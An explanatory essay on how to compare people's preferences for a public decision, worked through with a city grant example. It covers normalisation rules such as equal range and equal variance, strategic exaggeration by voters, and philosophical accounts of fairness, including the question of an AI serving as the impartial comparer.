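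This is more honest than presenting a weight as a psychological finding, and the council would have to defend the weight it used. Robbins, who called such comparisons normative, could accept all of this. But Hammond's view doesn't settle whether the council should adopt Ingrid's ethics or Omar's, or whether Clara cares more than Dev.

Binmore hopes to explain why people often agree. He distinguishes sympathy, which involves caring about another person, from empathy, which requires only seeing things from that person's point of view. He calls preferences between being one person and being another "empathetic preferences", and suggests that people use them to settle questions of fairness without a fight. In his account, people imitate those whose standards of comparison serve them well, until nobody would gain by adopting a different one. The members of a society can then come to share a standard,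 which would explain why a group of friends might quickly agree about who should get a spare concert ticket.

However, a standard that evolves in this way doesn't have to be impartial. Binmore accepts that it will come to reflect people's bargaining power. If people like Clara have long had more money and influence than people like Dev, the shared standard may favour her, and both of them may regard the result as fair. Binmore tries to explain how standards of fairness arise and doesn't claim that any higher standard justifies them. His account also gives little reason to expect agreement about the grant, because societies have had a very long time to develop habits for sharing food and chores but hardly any practice in weighing orchestras against research on mind-altering drugs.

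### An AI as the observer

Predicting people's preferences accurately would not give an AI a reason to use one person's weight rather than another's. An AI may still look like the observer Harsanyi needed, because it could learn far more than any person about what causes people's preferences. Suppose it can predict exactly how every resident of the city would rank every position and every lottery over positions. It would know that Ingrid's weight is 0.75 and Omar's is 1.5, but it could not choose between the weights on accuracy, because both predictions are correct.

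The AI could make only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. Adler has recommended such a rule, under which one position is at least as good as another only if everybody ranks it at least as high. If Ingrid and Omar have the lowest and highest weights in the city, agreement narrows w only to the interval from 0.75 to 1.5. This interval contains 10/9, so the rule doesn't decide the grant. Consulting more people could widen the interval but not narrow it.

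Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that many other rules have the same problem. Their theorem is a relative of Arrow's famous impossibility theorem about voting. It applies to any rule for combining people's rankings of positions that meets these conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers one position to another, the rule counts it as better.
- If one position is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
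- The rule treats all individuals alike.
- How the rule compares two positions depends only on how people rank those two.
- The rule works for a sufficiently wide variety of rankings.

According to the theorem, every such rule gives each person a veto. One position cannot count as better than a second if even one person strictly prefers the second. This holds even for rules that can leave some pairs unranked.

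Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping the fourth condition. A points system does so by giving a position more points the higher each person ranks it. But they argue that anyone willing to count places in a ranking could have counted them in Clara's and Dev's ordinary rankings, without asking anybody to imagine being someone else. They see more promise in a rule that chooses the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with individual rankings. That rule would have to be adapted to use people's preferences over lotteries, and they don't know of a version that works.

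Adding up the observers' utilities doesn't solve the problem either. If each observer has an equal chance of being Clara or Dev, Ingrid's average utilities are 53 for music and 40 for drug research, and Omar's are 39.5 and 50. Music has the higher total, at 92.5 against 90. But Omar's scale from 0 to 100 is as arbitrary as Dev's from 0 to 10. If Omar's ran from 0 to 200 instead, drug research would have the higher total, at 140 against 132. Music has the higher total only if a point on Omar's original scale counts for less than about 1.24 points on Ingrid's.

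To add up the observers' preferences, the AI has to compare how strongly Ingrid and Omar prefer some lives to others. It could ask further observers to imagine being Ingrid and being Omar, but they might disagree too, and the disagreement might not shrink with each round.

The AI could use extended preferences of its own, if it has any. They would come from its training, much as Ingrid's come from her upbringing, and knowing this wouldn't free the AI from their influence. The council would be consulting one more observer, whose values the AI's developers had partly chosen. The developers could instead end the regress by stipulating that every observer's scale has the same length. But a council that accepts such a rule could apply it directly to Clara's and Dev's utilities, without any observers.

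## Can a mathematical rule put everyone's preferences on one scale?

Giving every scale the same length is one example of a normalisation, a rule that rescales each person's utility function so that some feature of it is the same for everyone. Anyone who has Clara's and Dev's cardinal utilities can apply such a rule without consulting an observer, running a survey or scanning a brain. Each rule always produces one exact value for the relative weight w, but there are many such rules, and they give different answers about the grant.

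### Six rules and one grant

Each rule measures how widely a person's utilities spread over a list of options, then divides all of that person's utilities by the result. For a utility function u, the six measures are:

- **Zero-one:** max u − min u, the distance from the worst option to the best. The name comes from setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1.
- **Max-mean:** max u − mean u.
- **Mean-min:** mean u − min u.
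- **Equal variance:** √(average of (u − mean u)²), which is the standard deviation. Variance is its square, so equalising one equalises the other.
- **Equal mean absolute deviation from the median:** the average of |u − median u|.
- **Equal mean absolute difference:** the average of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of options.

The relative weight w is Clara's spread divided by Dev's. Music wins if w is less than 10/9 (about 1.11), the value at which the options tie.

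Clara's utilities are 10, 0, 1 and 9, and Dev's are 1, 10, 3 and 0. Clara's mean is 5, and her squared differences from it add up to 82, which gives a variance of 20.5 and a standard deviation of 4.53. Dev's mean is 3.5, and his squared differences add up to 61, which gives a variance of 15.25 and a standard deviation of 3.91. Clara's utilities are an average of 4.5 from her median of 5, and Dev's are an average of 3 from his median of 2. The gaps in utility between the six pairs of options add up to 38 for Clara and 32 for Dev.

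| Rule | Clara's spread | Dev's spread | w | Music's total | Drug research's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | 5 | 6.5 | 0.77 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| Mean-min | 5 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 2.29 | 2.86 |
| Equal variance | 4.53 | 3.91 | 1.16 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Equal deviation from the median | 4.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.33 |
| Equal mean difference | 6.33 | 5.33 | 1.19 | 1.77 | 1.88 |

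Two rules favour music and four favour drug research. Counting the rules on each side would be a poor way to decide, because anyone can invent more. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose the last three rules in the table and explain where the others came from. Sen suggested a version of mean-min in 1970, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli later suggested max-mean. Both argued that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness, since other rules look just as symmetrical.

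### Options that nobody would choose

If the list contains only music and drug research, each person has one better option and one worse option, and all six rules make the gap between the two options the same size for both people. This makes w equal to 10/9, and the two options tie. The rules therefore disagree in the table only because the list also includes the split and giving no grant, neither of which can win.

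Under equal variance, Dev's opinion of the split can change the result, even though the city would not choose the split either way. He currently gives it 3. If he thought it nearly worthless and gave it 0.5, his utilities would be more spread out, w would fall to 1.10, and the city would fund music instead of his research.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose a councillor proposes closing the concert hall, and Clara rates that option −10 while Dev rates it 1. Nobody would choose it, because Clara far prefers music and Dev likes music just as much as closing the hall. But Clara's range is now 20 and Dev's is still 10, so the zero-one rule gives Dev's ratings a weight of 2 relative to Clara's.

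| Option | Clara, rescaled | Dev, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund music | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Fund drug research | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Split the money | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Fund neither | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Close the concert hall | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Drug research now wins under all six rules. Clara's preference for music over drug research hasn't changed, but it covers only half of her new scale. Max-mean switches too, because its weight rises from 0.77 to 1.14. A councillor who wanted drug research to win could therefore get that result by proposing a very bad option.

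*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options can change the zero-one rule's ranking. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The paper's own measure sets each person's 0 and 1 using only options that are not dominated, so the concert hall proposal no longer affects the scale. Neither does the option of no grant, since both people prefer music to it. Dev's lowest remaining option is music, at 1, so his range is 9. Clara's is 10, so the weight is 10/9 again and the council is back to a tie.

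Equal variance can also change the winner when an option is listed twice. Suppose two laboratories could do the drug research equally well, and a clerk lists them separately. Clara's utilities are now 10, 0, 0, 1 and 9, and Dev's are 1, 10, 10, 3 and 0. Their standard deviations are 4.52 and 4.35, so w is 1.04 and music wins instead of drug research. The zero-one rule avoids this problem because a duplicate doesn't change anyone's best or worst option.

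### The case for equal ranges

Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for applying the zero-one rule and then adding up the results. Its best-known defence, *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999), starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

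Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the group's ranking depend on how strongly people prefer things. They prove that only relative utilitarianism meets the weakened conditions. They also quote an argument for giving up Arrow's original independence condition. According to this argument, if the evidence about strength has to come from people's own preferences, we can tell that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another person does only by looking at how each of them ranks x and y against other options.

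Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example that makes a persuasive case for considering preferences beyond the options on offer. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four children prefer the first option and one prefers the second. A rule that uses only preferences between these two options can't distinguish losing a toy from losing a life. To do that, it must also take into account that each of the four would regard dying as far worse than losing a toy, even though none of them dies under either option.

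The example supports setting each person's scale using all the options that could arise. Peitler and Schlag derive that version of the zero-one rule, as well as a version that uses only the menu, the options available now. Both versions treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy expected utility theory. They differ in which of two further conditions they relax:

- If preferences about options outside the menu may not affect the ranking, the scale has to depend on the menu.
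- If removing an option from the menu may not change how the remaining ones rank, the scale has to depend on all possible options.

Peitler and Schlag keep both conditions, but only for "comparable" options, meaning those that every person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the rest. The second laboratory is comparable, so listing it must not change the result. Listing the closure of the concert hall may change the result, because Clara finds closure worse than everything else on the list and it is therefore not comparable.

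The main step of their proof can be shown with two people and two imaginary options. Clara rates the first option 10 and Dev rates it 0, and their ratings for the second are reversed. Each option is best for one person and worst for the other, so a rule that treats people alike must count them as equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective ranking is a weighted sum of the two people's ratings. If Clara's weight is 1 and Dev's is w, then 10 must equal 10w, so w is 1. Both imaginary options are comparable, so removing them can't change how the original four rank. The full proof uses at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which is eight for Clara and Dev. Peitler and Schlag show that other rules also meet the conditions if there are fewer than five possible options.

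They also apply the rule, relative utilitarianism, to a pricing policy, where it disagrees with cost-benefit analysis, which measures gains and losses in money. A firm charges students $20 and adults $35 for the same product. Consumer surplus is the amount by which the product's value to buyers exceeds what they pay. Forcing the firm to charge everyone $30 would lower the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The total rises, so cost-benefit analysis favours the single price. Relative utilitarianism instead uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means getting the product at cost. On that scale, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are equally many students and adults, the students' loss is larger than the adults' gain, so relative utilitarianism favours separate prices.

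Karni and Weymark (2024) give a simpler argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They add one axiom to Harsanyi's, which is that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference on each person's zero-one scale. A coin toss between music and no grant is 0.95 better than drug research for Clara and 0.95 worse for Dev, so the council must be indifferent between the coin toss and drug research. But Clara and Dev both prefer music for certain to the coin toss, so the council must prefer music to the coin toss, and therefore to drug research.

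The argument is valid, but it depends on measuring strength this way. If the council measured strength in standard deviations instead, the same axiom would lead to equal variance, and the council would fund drug research. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their scale is a normative judgement and that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle rather than scientific proof.

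These results also assume that people agree about probabilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies cases where they don't, such as when Clara and Dev disagree about how likely a referendum is to pass. One of his axioms requires that if a person's preferences change in favour of an option, the group's preferences change in the same direction. According to Peitler and Schlag, Brandl has to weaken the Pareto condition because, when people's beliefs differ, no rule can satisfy both the full condition and expected utility theory.

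### Equal say and the case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend a different rule, the principle of equal say. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and wants to weigh the theories by how likely each is to be true. She has to compare how much is at stake according to each theory, which is formally the same problem as comparing Clara's stakes with Dev's. Under the principle, theories she finds equally probable should, in some sense, have equal influence over what she does. Applied to people, it means that everyone's preferences should have the same influence on the decision.

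In one test case, two people rate ten options. The first person rates nine of them 10 and the last one 0, while the second rates nine of them 0 and the last one 10. Their preferences are mirror images, so giving them equal say should mean counting a unit of each person's utility equally. But under max-mean, the first person's spread is 10 − 9 = 1 and the second's is 10 − 1 = 9, so a unit of the first person's utility counts nine times as much. Mean-min has the opposite bias. The other four rules treat the two people alike.

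One test of the zero-one rule compares two kinds of moral theory, called Bipolar and Outlier. A Bipolar theory puts nearly every option into one of two groups, such as permissible and forbidden. An Outlier theory rates most options about the same but a few as extremely good or bad. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The zero-one rule makes lying as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first. Under this rule, Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

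Suppose a Bipolar person rates five of ten options 0 and the other five 10, while an Outlier rates one option 0, one 10 and the other eight 5. Both sets of ratings have a range of 10, so the zero-one rule scales them equally, and the Bipolar person has far more influence over most choices. The standard deviation is 5 for the Bipolar person and about 2.24 for the Outlier, so the equal-variance rule gives each of the Outlier's units more than twice the weight of one of the Bipolar person's. This partly makes up the difference in influence.

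These cases help explain the grant results. Clara is nearly Bipolar, since she rates two options 10 and 9 and the other two 1 and 0. Dev loves one option and cares little for the rest. Equal deviation from the median disadvantages people like Clara most, while mean-min favours people like Dev and max-mean disadvantages them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think that test cases can settle the matter, so they offer two mathematical arguments.

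The first treats utility functions as points in space. With two options, a person's two utilities are the coordinates of a point on a graph. If the person is indifferent, the utilities are equal and the point lies on the diagonal. An indifferent person has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the diagonal. The same method works for four options in four dimensions. The indifferent point nearest to Clara's 10, 0, 1 and 9 is 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the distance is √82, or 9.06. Dev's distance is √61, or 7.81. Each distance is twice the person's standard deviation, so making the distances equal also makes the variances equal.

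This assumes that we measure distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the distances along each axis, as when counting city blocks, we get equal deviation from the median, with a weight of 1.5. If we count only the largest difference along any axis, we get the zero-one rule, with a weight of 1. There are infinitely many measures between these. Straight-line distance is based on squares, and using cubes instead would give a weight of about 1.08, so music would win. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer squares because straight-line distance treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste. A preference for cubes therefore seems a poor reason for a council to turn Dev down.

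The second argument starts from voting power, the chance that one more vote changes the result when nobody knows how everyone else will vote. If we give a person's preferences slightly more weight, the chance that this reverses the group's ranking of two options is proportional to the gap between that person's utilities for the two options. Making this chance, averaged over all pairs, equal for everyone means giving everyone's utilities the same mean absolute difference. But changing the result matters more to a person when the gap is large. If we multiply the chance of a change by the gap, the result is proportional to the gap squared. The squared gaps over all pairs add up to 328 for Clara and 244 for Dev, and these totals are proportional to the variances of their utilities. Equal say in this sense therefore requires equal variance.

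Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments support, which is the main reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it. The second argument seems better to me because it connects the squares to something people care about. However, it measures people's gains in units that the rule itself creates. It requires the rule to be self-consistent, but it doesn't show that one of Clara's normalised units matters as much as one of Dev's by any independent standard.

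The defenders of equal ranges and equal variance disagree about whether the options between a person's best and worst should affect the scale. Peitler and Schlag's conditions prevent additional comparable options from changing the scale, so adding a second laboratory can't affect the result. But a rule based only on the extremes can't distinguish a Bipolar person from an Outlier. Equal variance can distinguish them, but it needs a way to handle duplicate options.

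### What the common scale would mean

A council could adopt any of these rules for three different reasons, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between them.

Hausman defended the zero-one rule as a measure of how far people's preferences are satisfied. It is hard to believe as a measure of how strongly people want things, because it makes faint preferences count as much as passionate ones. An AI using the rule might still interpret the results that way.

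The council might instead want to limit some people's influence. Philosophers call someone a "utility monster" if their preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everyone else's in every decision. Even if Dev's preferences really were that strong, the council could scale them down because it thinks no resident should decide everything.

Or it might think there is no fact about who cares more, and simply want a scale that lets people reach an agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give range voting as an example, in which everyone scores each option from 0 to 1 and the option with the highest total wins.

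Equal say fits the last two reasons better. It may also suit people better than it suits moral theories. A critic could say that we can't be unfair to a theory, and that a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence. We can be unfair to Clara, but that doesn't show that fairness requires giving her equal say.

### Which decisions should set the scale?

A council could use a rule to set everyone's scale separately for each decision, based only on the options in that decision, or once for all decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the narrow and broad versions, and prefer the broad one.

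One reason is that narrow rules can produce cycles. Suppose a city compares a park, a pool and a library two at a time. One resident ranks them library, pool, park, another ranks them park, library, pool, and a third ranks them pool, park, library. With only two options on the menu, every narrow rule puts the same gap between them for each resident, so the majority wins. The pool beats the park, the library beats the pool, and the park beats the library.

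Their more important reason is that some decisions matter more to some people than to others. A narrow rule treats every decision as if it mattered equally to everyone with any preference about it. In the kindergarten example, with only two options available, it would let the fifth child die for the sake of four toys.

A broad rule averages the spread over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the city is equally likely to face the grant decision or the tram decision. The two tram options are 12 units apart for Dev and equal for Clara, so Dev's variance on the tram is 36 and Clara's is 0. Averaged over both decisions, Clara's variance is 10.25 and Dev's is 25.625. The weight is the square root of 10.25/25.625, or 0.63, and the city funds music. As with voting credits, caring about the tram reduces Dev's influence over the grant.

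A small change in the probabilities can reverse the result. If the tram decision has a 3% chance of arising, w is 1.12 and drug research wins, but at 4%, w falls to 1.106 and music wins.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't want these probabilities to change as people learn more, because then the scale would change too. Someone might make a choice knowing she would regret it once the scale had changed. They therefore use a fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities a person would assign before having any evidence. Clara's and Dev's priors may differ. The paper's reply is that combining people's preferences already requires shared probabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem does. That is true, but although people can often use polls to settle a disagreement about whether a referendum will pass, they can't use them to settle which probabilities to hold before seeing any evidence.

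The broad version is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing roughly where each option falls among all the options that could ever arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, because they want to say what makes a decision correct, not to give people a method for making one. A developer building an AI to advise the city does need a method, so she has to decide which decisions the program should consider, how likely each one is, and whether two laboratories count as one option or two. She could estimate the probabilities from the city's past decisions, but those reflect what past councils chose to put on the agenda. She can't work out from Clara's or Dev's preferences whether to give the tram 3% or 4%, and in this example that choice decides who gets the grant.

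### Who gains by exaggerating?

So far the rules have used people's true utilities. If the council has to ask people for their utilities, they may do better by lying.

Under the zero-one rule, honest answers give music a total of 1.1 and drug research 1.0. If Dev falsely claims to like music no better than no grant, his score for music drops from 0.1 to 0, and the two options tie. If the council breaks the tie with a coin toss, his expected utility rises from 1 to 5.5.

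In a large group, people may not know which options will be close. Someone who thinks every pair is equally likely to be close gains by raising her score for each option she likes more than average and lowering it for the others. Each further exaggeration helps as much as the last, so her best scores are all 1 or 0. Clara would give 1 to music and to the option of no grant, and 0 to the rest. Dev would give 1 to drug research and 0 to everything else. The council would no longer learn how strongly anyone felt about the options in between.

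Equal variance makes this kind of exaggeration costly. If Dev pushes his scores to the extremes, their spread increases, and the rule shrinks all of them to compensate. What he can expect to gain from a set of scores r is roughly proportional to

average of (r − mean r)(u − mean u),

where u is his true utility function. When the spread of r is fixed, this average is largest if r rises and falls in exact proportion to u, so honest scores serve him best. Giving 10 to drug research and 0 to everything else would gain him about 4% less.

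This result assumes that each person has only a small effect on the total, and that everyone believes every pair of options is equally likely to be close. Neither assumption holds for the grant, because Clara and Dev are the only two people involved and both can see that the real choice is between music and drug research.

Under equal variance, drug research wins the grant if Clara and Dev score honestly. But Clara can misreport her preferences by giving 10 to music, 0 to drug research and 5 to each of the other two options. This reduces her standard deviation from 4.53 to 3.54, which widens her gap between music and drug research on the common scale from 2.21 to 2.83. Her gap now exceeds Dev's 2.30, so music wins. If Dev does the same, all four options tie, including the split, which both of them would exchange for a coin toss.

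An AI that inferred preferences from behaviour might not avoid this. If Clara knew that a program was setting her scale from the petitions she signed, she could sign every petition against drug research and ignore the rest.

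## What could "fair" mean if no one has defined it first?

Even if Clara and Dev report their preferences honestly, someone still has to choose a rule for comparing them. With the same numbers, the council funds music if it gives everyone's scale the same range, and drug research if it gives everyone's scale the same variance. Both rules have defenders who call them fair. Suppose the council lets a program choose the rule and tells it only to be fair.

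If the developers define fairness as the highest total on scales of equal range, the program will calculate that music wins, but their choice of definition will have decided the result. Without a definition, the program has no standard to meet, and nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this is also a practical problem in machine learning. Training needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, so developers must first express fairness mathematically.

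The council could avoid the mathematics by giving a language model the instruction in plain English. But the decision would then depend on some idea of fairness from the model's training, which nobody had deliberately chosen and nobody could easily inspect.

It can be fine for a definition to settle a question. The definition of a prime number settles whether 91 is prime, for example, and nobody objects. People complain when a definition could easily have been different and the difference would have changed who won. They call such a decision arbitrary, which can mean several things.

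### Three ways to be arbitrary

Someone who calls a rule or a weight arbitrary may mean that:

- the facts don't fix it, so a person could know everything about Clara and Dev and still not know which weight is correct;
- no good reason supports it over the alternatives;
- it depends on details that should make no difference, such as people's names or the order of a list.

A rule can avoid one of these faults and have another. Under "always fund music", irrelevant details can't change the result because nothing can, but the council could give Dev no reason for the rule. Equal variance is supported by a serious argument about each person's chance of changing the result, but under it a clerk who lists the same laboratory project twice would move the grant from drug research to music. The result of a coin toss depends entirely on an irrelevant detail, the way the coin lands. There is still a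 good reason to toss a coin when two claims are equally good, since neither claimant deserves to lose.

Facts can also establish how much stronger one person's preferences are than another's without giving anyone a reason to act on the difference. Suppose neuroscientists discovered a true unit of desire and found that Clara feels everything twice as strongly as Dev. The council would still need a reason to spend public money according to the strength of people's feelings, and Dev could object that being excitable shouldn't give anyone a larger say.

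A developer who promises an algorithm that isn't arbitrary should therefore explain which complaint she is answering. She can test for irrelevant details, for example by swapping the names or listing an option twice, but she has to argue for the reasons behind the weight she chooses. If sceptics like Robbins are right, the facts don't determine that weight, whatever she does.

### Ignoring names

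She might begin with conditions that hardly anyone would reject. A fair rule's result shouldn't depend on which resident is called Clara, and the rule shouldn't choose an option if everybody prefers another one. All six rescaling rules the council considered meet both conditions, but they don't all give the same result for the grant.

Removing names from a rule also doesn't stop it from favouring particular people, because a description can still single them out. A rule that gives double weight to "any resident who plays the piano" favours Clara over Dev if Clara plays and Dev doesn't. Hiring software has a similar problem. Goodman lists a definition called fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm treats men and women fairly as long as it doesn't explicitly use an applicant's sex. Such an algorithm could still mark people down for years of part-time work, which would affect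 more women than men.

People disagree about what is relevant, so requiring a rule to ignore everything irrelevant doesn't settle what is fair. A group could divide food equally, by body weight or by hunger, without naming anyone in the rule. To choose between these rules, the group has to decide what gives a person a claim to food, which is the question a definition of fairness was supposed to answer.

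### The person who is hard to please

Most people would add that a fair decision treats everyone equally. That could mean giving people equal influence over the decision or making them equally satisfied with the result, and these aims conflict when one person is hard to please.

Suppose the city also has $100,000 for small projects, which it can divide in any proportion. Clara wants concerts, Dev wants public lectures on drug research, and this time neither minds what the other gets. Suppose too that we can measure their satisfaction on a common scale. Dev gains one point for every $1,000 the city spends on lectures, and Clara gains one for every $4,000 it spends on concerts.

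| Aim | Money for concerts | Money for lectures | Clara's satisfaction | Dev's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence over the money | $50,000 | $50,000 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Equal satisfaction | $80,000 | $20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest total satisfaction | $0 | $100,000 | 0 | 100 |

If the council moves from equal influence to equal satisfaction, Clara gains 7.5 points and Dev loses 30. Maximising the total leaves Clara with nothing. The example assumes someone has already solved the problem of comparing people's satisfaction, so solving it would not be enough for the council to know which division is fair.

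### Expensive tastes

It may seem unfair for Clara to get four times as much money as Dev because she is harder to please. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this kind of objection to equality of welfare, the view that a fair distribution makes people equally well off. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), he imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates refined tastes until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people are with ordinary food. Equality of welfare would require everyone else to help pay for what Louis eats and drinks.

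Dworkin thought Louis would be taking more than his fair share. If he was right, we must be able to define a fair share without asking how satisfied it makes Louis. Dworkin proposed that people should have equal resources, and one test is whether anybody would rather have someone else's share. Clara has $50,000 to spend on concerts, so she has no reason to envy Dev's $50,000. Her money buys her less satisfaction because of what she happens to like, and she has to plan around that. Rawls made a similar argument about a person who is distraught without expensive wines. He thought compensating people for such tastes treats them as "passive carriers of desires" who have no part in forming their own aims.

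Orchestral music illustrates the argument well, because someone who loves it needs dozens of players and a large hall, while someone who loves folk songs may need only a singer. Resources would also be easier for a program to equalize than satisfaction, because money is easier to count.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen agreed that Louis should get nothing extra, but for a different reason. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), he argued that Louis has no claim because he chose to develop his taste. Cohen also gave an example of tastes that people don't choose. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul can afford to fish, so he has no reason to envy Fred's resources, but he hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Cohen thought a society committed to equality should subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise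 leisure centres.

He applied the same reasoning to expensive tastes in music. Someone may be glad to love the music and regret only that it costs so much. She can take responsibility for her taste without being responsible for the music's price.

On this view, the strength of Clara's claim depends on how she acquired her taste. If she trained herself as an adult to be satisfied only by a full orchestra, she is like Louis. If a strict piano teacher formed her taste when she was a child and she can't lose it now, she is more like Paul. Her high salary weakens her claim either way, because Cohen cared about people's resources as well as their satisfaction.

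Cohen gave separate arguments for counting resources and satisfaction. A cheerful man whose legs are paralysed should get a wheelchair even if he is happier than most people who can walk, so satisfaction isn't all that matters. Another man can move his arms better than most people but has severe pain afterwards. He should get medicine for the pain even though he lacks no ability, so resources aren't all that matters. Cohen concluded that people should have equal access to what he called advantage, which includes both resources and satisfaction.

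A program that followed Cohen would therefore still need to compare people's overall advantage, and Cohen admitted he had nothing systematic to say about how to do that. It would also have to judge which tastes people could have avoided, and Cohen found it hard to say even whether grumpy people are to blame for being grumpy.

Dworkin later argued that views like Cohen's either amount to ordinary equality of welfare or depend on a faulty account of luck. For example, Louis didn't choose the temperament that made refinement attractive to him. If that makes his taste a matter of luck, a view like Cohen's would give him his claret. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* defends the distinction between luck and choice against Dworkin's arguments. Even if the distinction is sound, the council would have to decide where to draw it in Clara's case.

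Under equal resources, Clara and Dev would each get half of the original grant for their projects, but both would rather toss a coin for all of it. A defender of equal resources could treat the equal split as a starting point for trade and let each of them exchange their half for a 50% chance of getting the whole grant.

### When a coin toss is fairer

In that trade, both people expect to gain. Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi concerns cases in which a coin toss adds nothing to the expected total. At the tie point, where w is 10/9, a council that ranks options by the weighted sum must be indifferent between music, drug research and a coin toss between them. Diamond thought the coin toss would be better because it gives each person a chance, while funding music outright gives Dev none.

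Expected utility theory rules this out. If drug research is exactly as good as music, we can replace it with music in the coin toss. Both sides of the coin then lead to music, so the toss must be exactly as good as music for certain. Diamond accepted this reasoning for a person's choices about their own life but rejected it for society, which may also care about how it reaches a result.

A utilitarian can reply that once the coin has landed on music, Dev is no better off than if the council had chosen music without tossing it. Tossing a coin also raises the puzzle of when to stop. If a toss is fairer than funding music for certain, the council should apparently toss again each time the coin lands on music, since it still has a choice between the two.

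Diamond's defenders can answer that Dev has already had his chance, so the council owes him no second toss. But then the council has to treat "music after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "music without one". It can then prefer the coin toss and still satisfy expected utility theory. However, Clara's and Dev's utilities in the table don't include a value for a fair procedure, so the developers would have to add one.

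They would also have to decide how large it should be. If w is 1, music scores 11, drug research scores 10 and the coin toss averages 10.5, half a point less than choosing music. Some people would accept that loss to give Dev a chance. Hardly anyone would toss a coin to decide whether a nurse should relieve one patient's severe pain or fetch another a slightly nicer ice cream. So whether a toss is fair depends partly on how close the claims are to equal.

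### Is fairness whatever people agree to?

The council could instead let Clara and Dev decide between themselves what "fair" means. Yudkowsky (2008) explores this idea in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a dialogue between three people who find a blueberry pie in a forest. Yancy wants to divide it into thirds. Zaire, who is hungry, thinks it would be fair for him to get half and the others a quarter each. Xannon also favours thirds, but suggests resolving the dispute fairly by averaging everyone's proposals. Zaire would then get 14/36 of the pie and the other two 11/36 each.

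Neither of the others accepts this. Zaire asks why an opinion should count twice because two people hold it, and Yancy objects that averaging rewards selfishness. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) quotes a later version of the story in which Zaire wants the whole pie. If the other two still proposed thirds, averaging would give him 5/9, more than the half he asked for in the original. So people could gain by exaggerating what they think is fair, just as they can by exaggerating what they want.

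The argument about averaging rests on a dispute about what fairness is. Xannon thinks fairness must depend on what people accept, because it exists only in their minds. Yancy replies that people may also disagree about how to combine their opinions, and then about how to settle that disagreement, without end. Yancy also imagines a society that treats women as property, where nobody complains because it has never occurred to anyone that things could be different. Yancy considers this society unfair anyway, and holds that "fairness is symmetry". Zaire suspects that the word is only a tool for getting more pie, and that whoever defines it will end up with the food.

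Yudkowsky mostly sides with Yancy. In a follow-up, he argues that if "fair" meant only "what everyone agrees is fair", the word would be empty, because people would have nothing to agree about. He also thinks some demands are too great. If someone insists that the fair procedure is to let him dictate the result, the others can refuse without being unfair to him.

We could avoid the charge of emptiness by instead calling a division fair if everyone freely accepts it, because we can observe whether people accept a deal without first knowing what "fair" means. But this definition might still count Yancy's imagined society as fair if its members accept their roles. It also gives the council no answer if Clara and Dev can't agree.

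Symmetry at least rules out letting Clara or Dev dictate. It also clearly supports equal shares of the pie, but only because the story is simple. The pie belongs to nobody, it is easy to divide, and Yudkowsky intends no relevant difference between the people who found it. If Zaire were starving, or if his wife had baked the pie for him, equal shares would no longer be obviously fair.

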